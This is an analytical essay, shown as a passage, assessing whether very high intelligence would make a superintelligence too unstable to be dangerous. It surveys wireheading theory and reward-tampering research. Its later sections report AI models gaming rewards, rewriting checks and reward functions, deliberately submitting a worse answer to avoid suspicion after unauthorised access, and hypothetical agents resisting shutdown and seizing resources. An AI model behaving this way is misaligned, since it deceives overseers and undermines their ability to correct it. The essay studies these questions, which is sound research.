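# Whether Very High Intelligence Is Maladaptive, and Whether a Superintelligence Would Be Too Unstable to Be Dangerous

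## The argument and what it would have to show

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all kinds of thinking. Nobody has built one, and many researchers fear that whoever does will lose control of it, with results that could include human extinction. One unusual reply is that very high intelligence is maladaptive. On this view, a mind past some level of intelligence would become absorbed in itself, break down or get nothing done, so a superintelligence would be too unstable to be dangerous. Biologists call a trait maladaptive when it makes an organism worse at surviving or reproducing, but in debates about AI the word more often means that a trait makes an agent worse at achieving its goals. The core of the reply, referred to here as the threshold claim, is that beyond some level, more intelligence makes an agent less stable or less effective.

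Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the plainest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk delivered at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on the site Idle Words. The talk is a comic attack on the fear of runaway AI, and the argument takes up only a few lines of it. Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, proficiency with language or the capacity to predict the future, and that without a definition nobody knows whether anyone could maximise it. Cegłowski suggests that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might be crippled by despair, spend all its time in "Buddha-like contemplation", or become obsessed with the risk of hyperintelligence and blog about that.

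Two other passages of the talk are usually cited with this one. In the first, Cegłowski recalls a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke and play the video game World of Warcraft. He concludes that one cannot simply assume an intelligent agent will want to improve itself or conquer the galaxy. In the second, he argues that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He therefore thinks the "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI with a trivial goal and catastrophic methods, would more likely write poems about paperclips than destroy the universe.

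Only the remark about a trade-off is a threshold claim. The idle roommate is evidence for a threshold only if his intelligence caused his idleness, and nothing in the story suggests that a less intelligent man of the same temperament would have done more.

### The case for danger

Cegłowski was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous. The case rests on two ideas that are older than the book. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Because a search for good plans can serve any goal, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis. For example, a brilliant system might care only about counting the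 grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. One, a small concession to the threshold claim, is that a mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid would probably soon stop being clever.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that final goals may vary without limit, but the means useful for achieving them vary much less. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and becomes more intelligent, better equipped and richer in resources. Agents with many different final goals therefore have reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. People can switch machines off, and they use resources that the machines could use, so their interests conflict even if the machines have no malice. Even a modest goal may not prevent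 this. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

The argument for catastrophe needs further steps, which Tarsney (2025) lays out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* First, agents tend to seek power by default. Second, developers cannot be very confident before releasing a system that they have trained this tendency out of it, because intelligence guarantees no particular goals and instilling the right ones is hard. Third, a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would put humanity at catastrophic risk. Tarsney defends the first step partly with a formal model, in which power is a convergent goal because a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing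 the agent's goals, so the result is less predictive than it seems. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is less persuaded. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claims that agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for danger needs the last claim. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that it takes substantial further assumptions to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to the conclusion that machines will resist shutdown catastrophically.

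These are more serious versions of the point about the roommate, and they show that it counts against instrumental convergence, if it counts against anything. Orthogonality already allows for a superintelligence that wants to be idle. Bostrom anticipated a similar objection. He argues that even a superintelligence without rivals would want more computing power than it needs to run its mind "along with some virtual reality", because more resources would let it run faster and longer, with backups and better defences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, addressed the roommate directly in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI grants that humans are not maximisers and that engineers might manage to build machines with limited ambitions, but it argues that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness and that nobody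 profits from a system that plays World of Warcraft perfectly and does nothing else.

### What kind of failure

Whether a superintelligence could be ineffective depends on what "intelligence" means. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a superintelligence that achieves nothing is close to a contradiction. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), collects other people's informal definitions, and some of these, such as the ability to solve hard problems, allow an agent to be intelligent and still achieve little. The threshold claim makes sense only if intelligence is a general ability to learn, reason and solve problems, which an agent may fail to use well.

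Defenders of the claim may suspect a switch between two senses of "intelligence", one that makes superintelligence look likely and another that makes it look dangerous. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made roughly that complaint about the standard case for danger. Häggström (2021) replied that the case survives because it needs only the instrumental sense, the capacity to find effective means. The reply is good, but it leaves open whether a machine that keeps getting better at solving problems will also keep applying that skill to anything.

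Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions serve one consistent set of goals. Stability is the degree to which an agent keeps its goals and keeps functioning over time, including when it changes itself. With these terms, we can distinguish three versions of the threshold claim.

In the self-absorption version of the argument, the mind works well but loses interest in the world. Cegłowski's contemplative machine is an example. Menezes (2016) gives an academic version in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, arguing that a designed superintelligence will sooner or later rewrite its own measure of success so that nothing remains to be done, and then become inert. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its makers meant the reward to encourage. Such a machine would meet its own altered standard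 of success, and it might be entirely coherent and stable for as long as its power supply lasted.

In the pathology version of the argument, the mind becomes unstable. It despairs, or malfunctions in some way that resembles mental illness, and stops working as it did. Cegłowski's joke that Google's advertising software would drive itself off a cliff if it became conscious is an example.

In the version about practical ineffectiveness, the agent still has goals and acts on them, but it makes little lasting progress. It deliberates endlessly or undoes its own earlier work. The problem is usually a loss of coherence, and researchers have tried to measure this version of the idea through the "hot mess" hypothesis, which is that smarter agents behave less coherently.

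Evidence for one version of the argument seldom supports another. If gifted people suffered more depression, that would bear on whether high intelligence is linked to pathology, but not on whether a machine will tamper with its reward. A sceptic who says that a highly intelligent mind would despair, then that it would be serene, and then that it would be idle has made three different claims, and the first two can hardly be true of the same mind at the same time.

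### Claims that look similar

The threshold claim is a prediction about how a superintelligence will behave, assuming engineers can build one. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that even human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, the threshold claim will never apply to any machine.

Others expect a superintelligence to be good. Petersen (2016) makes the most careful case for this in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Petersen argues that complex goals are too intricate to program in advance, so a machine must learn them, and that learning a final goal means making one's goals and beliefs cohere with each other. A program that can be copied has no sharp boundary between itself and its successors, or between itself and the people whose purposes it carries on. If it pursued coherence far enough, it would therefore include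 everyone's goals, which comes close to ethical reasoning. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits that the argument may fail for a machine with a very simple goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung responds to such arguments by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. A machine could write excellent ethics papers without being motivated to act on them.

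Petersen's hope and the threshold claim are both reassuring, but evidence for one will often be evidence against the other. Petersen's hope depends on great intelligence making a mind more coherent, while much of the threshold claim's appeal rests on it making a mind less coherent.

Another argument is that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and one proposed explanation is a "great filter", a barrier that nearly all life fails to pass. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, considers whether AI is that barrier. Intelligence would then be maladaptive in the sense that intelligent species fail to survive. But the members of a failed civilisation may each have been sane, and the proposed cause of the failure is that AI is dangerous, so the argument is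 a poor reason to be calm about superintelligence.

### The four premises

To get from a clever mind's troubles to the conclusion that superintelligence is no threat, the argument needs all of the following:

1. There is a threshold of intelligence beyond which agents become less stable or less effective.
2. The threshold applies to minds that people build as well as to minds that evolved.
3. A mind past the threshold is harmless.
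4. Nobody repairs the fault, including the system itself.

Cegłowski's "maybe" is enough to cast doubt on certainty of doom, but reassurance requires a stronger case. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later one a 70% chance if those before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That would be some reassurance, but it would leave most of the worry in place.

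Nearly every kind of evidence bears on the first premise. Theory might show that any sufficiently capable agent must go wrong. Animal studies show the drawbacks of intelligence and when its benefits outweigh them, and large studies of human populations can show whether the most intelligent people fare worse. Comparisons of weaker and stronger AI models show whether such a trend has begun in AI. But the threshold's location matters as much as its existence, which makes the premise harder to satisfy than it looks. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. A breakdown that begins only above that level would come too late to prevent this. Menezes accepts this for the self-absorption version of the argument, granting that the familiar dangers apply to every designed system that is smarter than people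 but can't yet defeat the protections around its measure of success. Better protections therefore widen the range of capability in which a system is dangerous.

Cegłowski's own talk contains an argument against the second premise. Early on, he observes that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and he draws a comparison with speed. Someone who had never seen a motorcycle might think nothing could outrun a cheetah, and evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle. If engineers can escape evolution's limits, they may escape its trade-offs too. Bostrom likewise warns against reading human drives into artificial minds, which need not care about anything that people care about. A mind that did not want a purpose would not despair at lacking one.

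A sceptic could still reply that a system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing might inherit some human weaknesses, just as Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. The direct way to find out is to experiment on AI models and observe AI agents working over long periods. Findings about animals and people are relevant only to the extent that the fault comes from intelligence itself rather than from how evolution built brains. Menezes would not count them at all for the self-absorption version of the argument, because he expects only designed minds to become inert, while evolved minds keep their drive to persist.

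The third premise depends most on the word "unstable" without examining what it means. The word could describe an inert machine or an erratic one. Both are unreliable, but only the inert one is obviously safe, and MIRI points out that unstable goals need not be humane. The relevant evidence is how malfunctioning agents, human and artificial, use the power they already have.

The fourth premise concerns repair, which gets little attention from either side. Cegłowski remarks that he cannot become a better neurosurgeon by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it, and that an artificial mind may be just as interconnected. MIRI answers that software can patch itself and restart, or copy its code to build an improved successor. Bostrom's reasoning about convergent means implies that a system that still has its goals has a reason to protect them from its own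 decay. Its makers have a commercial reason to prevent this decay too, since a machine that only contemplates earns nothing, and they can retrain it or go back to an earlier version. The fourth premise holds only if nobody notices the fault in time or nobody can fix it. Menezes thinks reward-tampering cannot be fixed, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat any safeguard that a human designer thought of. That conclusion follows only if the machine would have a reason to try.

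## Theory: agents that seize their own reward

Menezes's inert machine is an extreme case of wireheading, a term that comes from wires implanted in rats' brains. James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University discovered by accident that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of the brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), the two let rats deliver the current themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat spent three hours in a box with a lever that switched on the current and half an hour with a lever that did nothing. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, a region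 in the middle of the brain, pressed the working lever regularly for long periods, while rats with the electrode at some other sites did everything they could to avoid the current.

Later experiments measured how strong the attraction was. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a rat that pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats learned mazes to reach the pedal and ran straight to it on the first run of the day, before they had felt any current. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted, but those with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to have enough after a while.

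These rats were obsessed with an internal reward, but they learned routes and endured pain to get it, so they had little in common with Cegłowski's contemplative machine.

A 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex explains why wireheading might begin only above some level of intelligence. Animals evolved no defence against heroin because, until recently, none was clever enough to make it. Similarly, an AI that learns from rewards might work well at the level of a dog or a person, then fail once it was intelligent enough to find and reprogram its own reward mechanism. This is probably the most credible form of the threshold claim, because it includes a mechanism for the failure and a reason nobody would have seen it earlier. But the failure might not be harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) compares such an AI to a bear cub trained with fish, whose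 training can fail once it is an adult grizzly that understands its own strength.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run such agents, but studying them shows what agents would do if a lack of intelligence never limited them.

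Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which turns the environment's output into what the agent observes. At first the program changes nothing. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

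The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it tries to maximise its future rewards. It will program the delusion box to report a reward of 1 every time. Suppose it believes with probability *p* that the box exists, and expects an average reward of *r* if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent would receive perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, for example, it will do so by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

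The goal-seeking agent succeeds once, when its observations match its goal, and it prefers to succeed sooner, so it will fake the observations if that is quicker than doing the work. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it will have the box produce observations it can predict perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It can learn that it has a delusion box, but many possible environments contain one, and the agent can't find out which of them it is in by observing a sequence it programmed itself. It has to observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box, and that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

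They offer these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as rigorous theorems. All four agents have the same unlimited intelligence, but only those that value something they can fake end up deluding themselves. Menezes's prediction therefore can't hold for every designed superintelligence, because whether a machine deludes itself depends on what it values.

### Judging plans by present goals

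Some agents would have no reason to tamper with their reward even if they could. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out which designs have this property. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it, as the delusion box does.

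Their main example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but by mistake the initial reward function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing on the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. There are also two special tiles that let the agent change what rocks and diamonds are worth. Different designs behave very differently:

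| Design | How it scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | By the rewards it would receive, under whatever reward function is in force at the time | Changes the tiles so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Present-goal agent that anticipates changes | By its present reward function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
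| Present-goal agent that ignores changes | By its present reward function, as if it would always act on it | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learner | By its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The formulas for the standard learner and the present-goal agents differ by one subscript. The standard learner adds up R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at a future time *t* and Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function in force at that time. A present-goal agent planning at time *k* adds up R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) instead, so it scores every future state by its current reward function. It therefore gains nothing from a plan to install a function that gives higher rewards, because it doesn't use the new function to judge the plan. Similarly,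 a parent who wants their children to be healthy has no reason to take a drug that would make the parent content even if the children were ill.

This is the main reply to Menezes, who argued that a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard. Everitt and colleagues largely agree with him about safeguards. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They propose removing the agent's motive to seize its reward, which they argue would work however capable the agent became.

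The agent that anticipates changes avoids wireheading, but it also avoids the one person who could correct its faulty goal. This is a very small-scale example of the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted, and it gives little support to the hope that superintelligence would be harmless.

The solution also has limits. Everitt and colleagues assume, for example, that nobody else responds to the contents of the reward function. If others could read it, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. Judging plans by the present reward function also doesn't prevent an agent from feeding that function false information. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

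Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy, which he discusses in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The agent calculates utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. For example, a car that knows it has tricked its GPS still believes that it is parked in the wrong place. Hibbard's agent needs an accurate model, but he points out that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

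### What training produces

The training method partly determines which of these designs engineers get. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward, so if the system tampers during training and its reward goes up, training will strengthen the tampering. A present-goal agent must be able to predict the results of a plan and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that standard algorithms may also differ in how they treat future changes to their goals. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may anticipate such changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action next, may ignore them.

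Developers train language models to predict human text, then train them further with rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the models want reward. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes a system, but that the system need not want it. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer compares this to always breeding from the best dog in a litter, when the dogs never learn that there was a competition. Cohen, who studies the behaviour of advanced agents, replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to find out what scores points. It must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with those observations. This seems right for agents that work out their task as they go, but a narrowly trained system might never think about reward.

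Small language models will inflate their own rewards when they can. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do simple tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. With external grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since Llama's grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they didn't affect its reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

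Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy if it always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most some lower amount *r*. An agent that works honestly for one step then loses at least 1 − *r*, because it can never earn more than 1 per step later to make up the loss. The proof assumes that the agent can always tamper, so it doesn't cover the case where someone notices and switches the agent off.

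These models are far from superintelligent, so simple wireheading requires access to the reward but very little intelligence. A defender of the threshold claim can reply that a more intelligent system will gain access its makers never intended to grant. Some evidence shows models exploiting access in more elaborate ways. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence, because the models tampered less than 1% of the time on new tasks and the training was artificial. Still, further training in harmlessness did not eliminate the behaviour.

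Other researchers now deliberately give models the opportunity to game their reward. In the coding tests of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model can edit the program that evaluates its work, and it cheats by replacing real checks with print statements so that its work always passes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

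The best evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained these copies on invented documents about what the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

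This gives some support to the idea that more training of this kind shifts a model's attention from its task to its score. But the late copy of o3 kept working, and broke its promise in order to finish the job. Højmark and colleagues treat seizing the reward process itself as a limiting case of reward-seeking, and o3 did not attempt this in the test. They also recount an incident from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This suggests that a system pursuing a score may also have to consider the people who can take that score away.

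### Protecting the reward

Ring and Orseau's paper gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would become inert after seizing its reward. In the second half, they allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can then get the maximum reward only while its code remains intact. They analyse a simple case in which the agent can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that has no reward. In that case, the best policy for maximising reward is the same as the best policy for surviving.

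This agent can still see its surroundings, because it needs to falsify only its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, which makes it harder for them to notice threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. However, an agent devoted to survival might be timid. In some environments, once it suspects that an action will delete its code, it will never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

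*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more general argument that such an agent would be dangerous. In its example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on it will try to control what the camera sees.

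Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this argument in the Hear This Idea interview:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the theory about the camera.
4. It can test the theories cheaply.
5. Its available actions are varied enough to make taking over the world possible.
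6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

These will not hold for every system. Cohen thinks the third would fail for a chess program, because the theory that winning brings reward is much simpler than any theory about a computer on Earth.

The interviewer in effect raises the self-absorption argument, asking why the agent wouldn't just overwrite a number in memory and stop, since that is much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, and the agent would lose all its later rewards. It would therefore have to secure the computer as well. The computer would never be secure enough, because reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million would still be an improvement. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for every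 joule of usable energy on Earth to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans".

A present-goal agent whose reward function described the world itself would have no reason to do any of this. But Cohen and colleagues consider agents that must learn their goal from a signal. Such an agent can't prove from any observation that the signal was only evidence about its goal rather than the goal itself. The direct learner in the rocks-and-diamonds example avoids this problem only because its designers have told it how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, within their model, the agent can't learn this relationship from data, and that the design is highly sensitive to mistakes in how the relationship is specified.

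How far a wireheaded agent would go to protect itself depends on how much it discounts future reward. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per step until someone shuts it down, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step. Its expected total is 1/0.01, or 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the total to 1/0.001, or 1,000. If each step counts only 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2, and the same cut in risk raises it only to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 9.9.

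The difference matters most when the agent has to give up reward to protect itself. If it must go without reward for ten steps while it makes itself safer, and still faces the 1% risk during that time, the patient agent should do it, because its expected total rises from 100 to about 904. The impatient agent should not give up even one step of reward, since its total would fall from about 9.2 to 8.8. But an agent that counts each later step 0.99 times as much as the one before would give up as many as 29 steps. Impatience also doesn't guarantee safety, because even the most impatient of these agents would accept protection if it lost no reward by doing so.

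An agent could also be harmless because it has nothing left to gain. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Once it had faked its success, it would have no more reward to protect and might well become as inert as Menezes predicts. By contrast, the Slate Star Codex post describes a hypothetical AI whose reward is a number with no upper limit. It sets the number as high as its memory allows, then takes over the world's computers to get more memory.

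Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as one way to make advanced agents safer, though they have concerns about it. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban certain powerful long-term planners. A superintelligence that seized its own reward could be fairly harmless if it cared little about the future, but people who want machines to carry out long projects have a reason to build ones that care a great deal about the future.

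## Theory: agents that lose their reasons to act or fail to keep their goals

A machine could also stop acting without tampering with its reward, if it concluded that its goal was not worth pursuing. Murphy (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Rationality, and the World Wide Web* that a mind able to improve itself would eventually question its final goals, find no rational support for them, and then either deliberate forever or shut down.

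The difficulty is that a final goal serves no other goal. A machine running a paperclip factory could justify ordering steel or repairing a conveyor belt, because both help it make paperclips. But if it asked why it should make paperclips at all, it would have no further goal to appeal to. A chess program will never have this problem, because it can't ask why it should win. Only a mind that can examine its own motives could fail in this way, which would explain why nobody has seen the failure in simpler machines.

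Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, call the same failure a loss of the "meaning of life". They trace it to the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about how the world is cannot prove how it ought to be. They think it is most likely in a machine that can revise its own goals. Their example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and then act on that.

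### Ways to halt

Turchin and Denkenberger's paper lists several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, and two of its sections are about advanced AIs that stop working. Some of the causes are ordinary engineering faults. A stray particle could flip one bit in the memory that stores the machine's goal. A mistake by the first programmers could lie dormant until very late. A machine that rewrites its own code may add bugs each time, and it may have to restart to run the new version, losing control of its surroundings while it does. It might also build an improved copy of itself for testing, and the copy might resist when the machine tries to delete it.

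They also mention a real case, Eurisko, a self-improving program from around 1980. One of its rules kept copying itself and brought the program down, and another tampered with the program's internal measure of usefulness. Eurisko shows that a program can wreck itself by self-modification, but it was far less intelligent than a person, so it is no evidence that such failures begin at some very high level of intelligence.

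The other causes are "philosophical landmines", ideas that could make an AI halt, loop endlessly or become dangerous. The AI might find that its goals contradict each other. It might doubt that it exists, or decide that it lives in a simulation and try to satisfy whoever runs it. If its goal is to make people immortal, it might conclude that it can't succeed because the universe will eventually end.

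One landmine, which Turchin and Denkenberger take from Bostrom, affects an agent that wants to maximise the total value in the universe. If the universe already contains infinite value, the total is infinite whether the agent saves ten lives or none, so every action scores the same. The agent then has no reason to prefer acting to stopping, and what it does will depend on how its program breaks ties. Its designers might avoid the problem by having it count only the difference it makes, as most people do.

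Turchin and Denkenberger also infer from Alan Turing's halting problem that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing proved only that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, and programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop or that it won't. Even if nobody could predict whether a machine would halt, that wouldn't make a halt likely.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider a late halt improbable, and they hope that a superhuman AI would find ways to recover from most bugs. They still count halting as one of the catastrophes, because by then the AI might be running critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs, all of which would stop working when it did. Military drones might also carry on without supervision.

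### Whether a goal needs a justification

Hume's theory of motivation suggests a reply to Murphy. Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to work out how to get what they want, or to discover that the thing they want doesn't exist, but their desires come from elsewhere and don't need a rational justification. For example, parents who conclude that no argument justifies their love for their children usually keep taking care of them.

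The same is true of a machine that chooses actions by their effect on its goal. Suppose the factory machine expects to make a million more paperclips if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. If it then discovers that nothing justifies making paperclips, neither number changes, so it keeps running. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a mathematical version of this reply. A present-goal agent, like the one that avoided the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, would have no reason to switch off its goals.

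Some designers want goals to be less stable than this. Human values change, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to humanity's old values. The book therefore proposes an agent that must periodically redefine its utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are), even if its current function doesn't favour doing so.

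Murphy's conclusion also requires a reason to prefer stopping. If no goal has any justification, neither does the goal of acting only on justified goals. Shutting down or spending eternity on philosophy would then be as arbitrary as making paperclips.

Many philosophers think Hume gave reason too small a role. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may have all his facts right and plan well, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues that a reflective mind can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, and that it then needs a reason before acting. Murphy starts from a similar idea.

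But Parfit and Korsgaard also think that reason supports some ends, such as avoiding agony or respecting other people. If they are right, a superintelligence that responded to reasons would find something worth doing, and it might resemble the ethical machine that Petersen hopes for. Murphy's argument works only if reason can make a mind give up its goals but can't recommend any others. This view is possible but awkward to defend. Bostrom adds that a machine could be excellent at finding means to its ends without whatever faculty makes people respond to such reasons.

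The argument is strongest for machines that have to find out what is worth doing, as in Turchin and Denkenberger's example. Such a machine could conclude that nothing is worth doing, but if it weighs possibilities by their probability, it will be indifferent to what it does only if it is certain of that conclusion. Suppose it is 99% sure that nothing matters, gives a 1% chance to the view that human happiness matters, and can produce 100 units of happiness. The expected value of acting is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, while the expected value of stopping is zero, so it should act. By the same calculation, the machine should not deliberate forever, because people go without the extra happiness while it thinks. A machine that had to prove its goal correct before doing anything might never act, but its designers would notice the problem fairly soon.

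### Goals that refer to a mistaken model

An agent could remain motivated but lose track of its goal. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. Programmers who specify a goal by hand have to use an ontology they understand. If the agent later adopts a better model, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it must translate its goal before it can plan.

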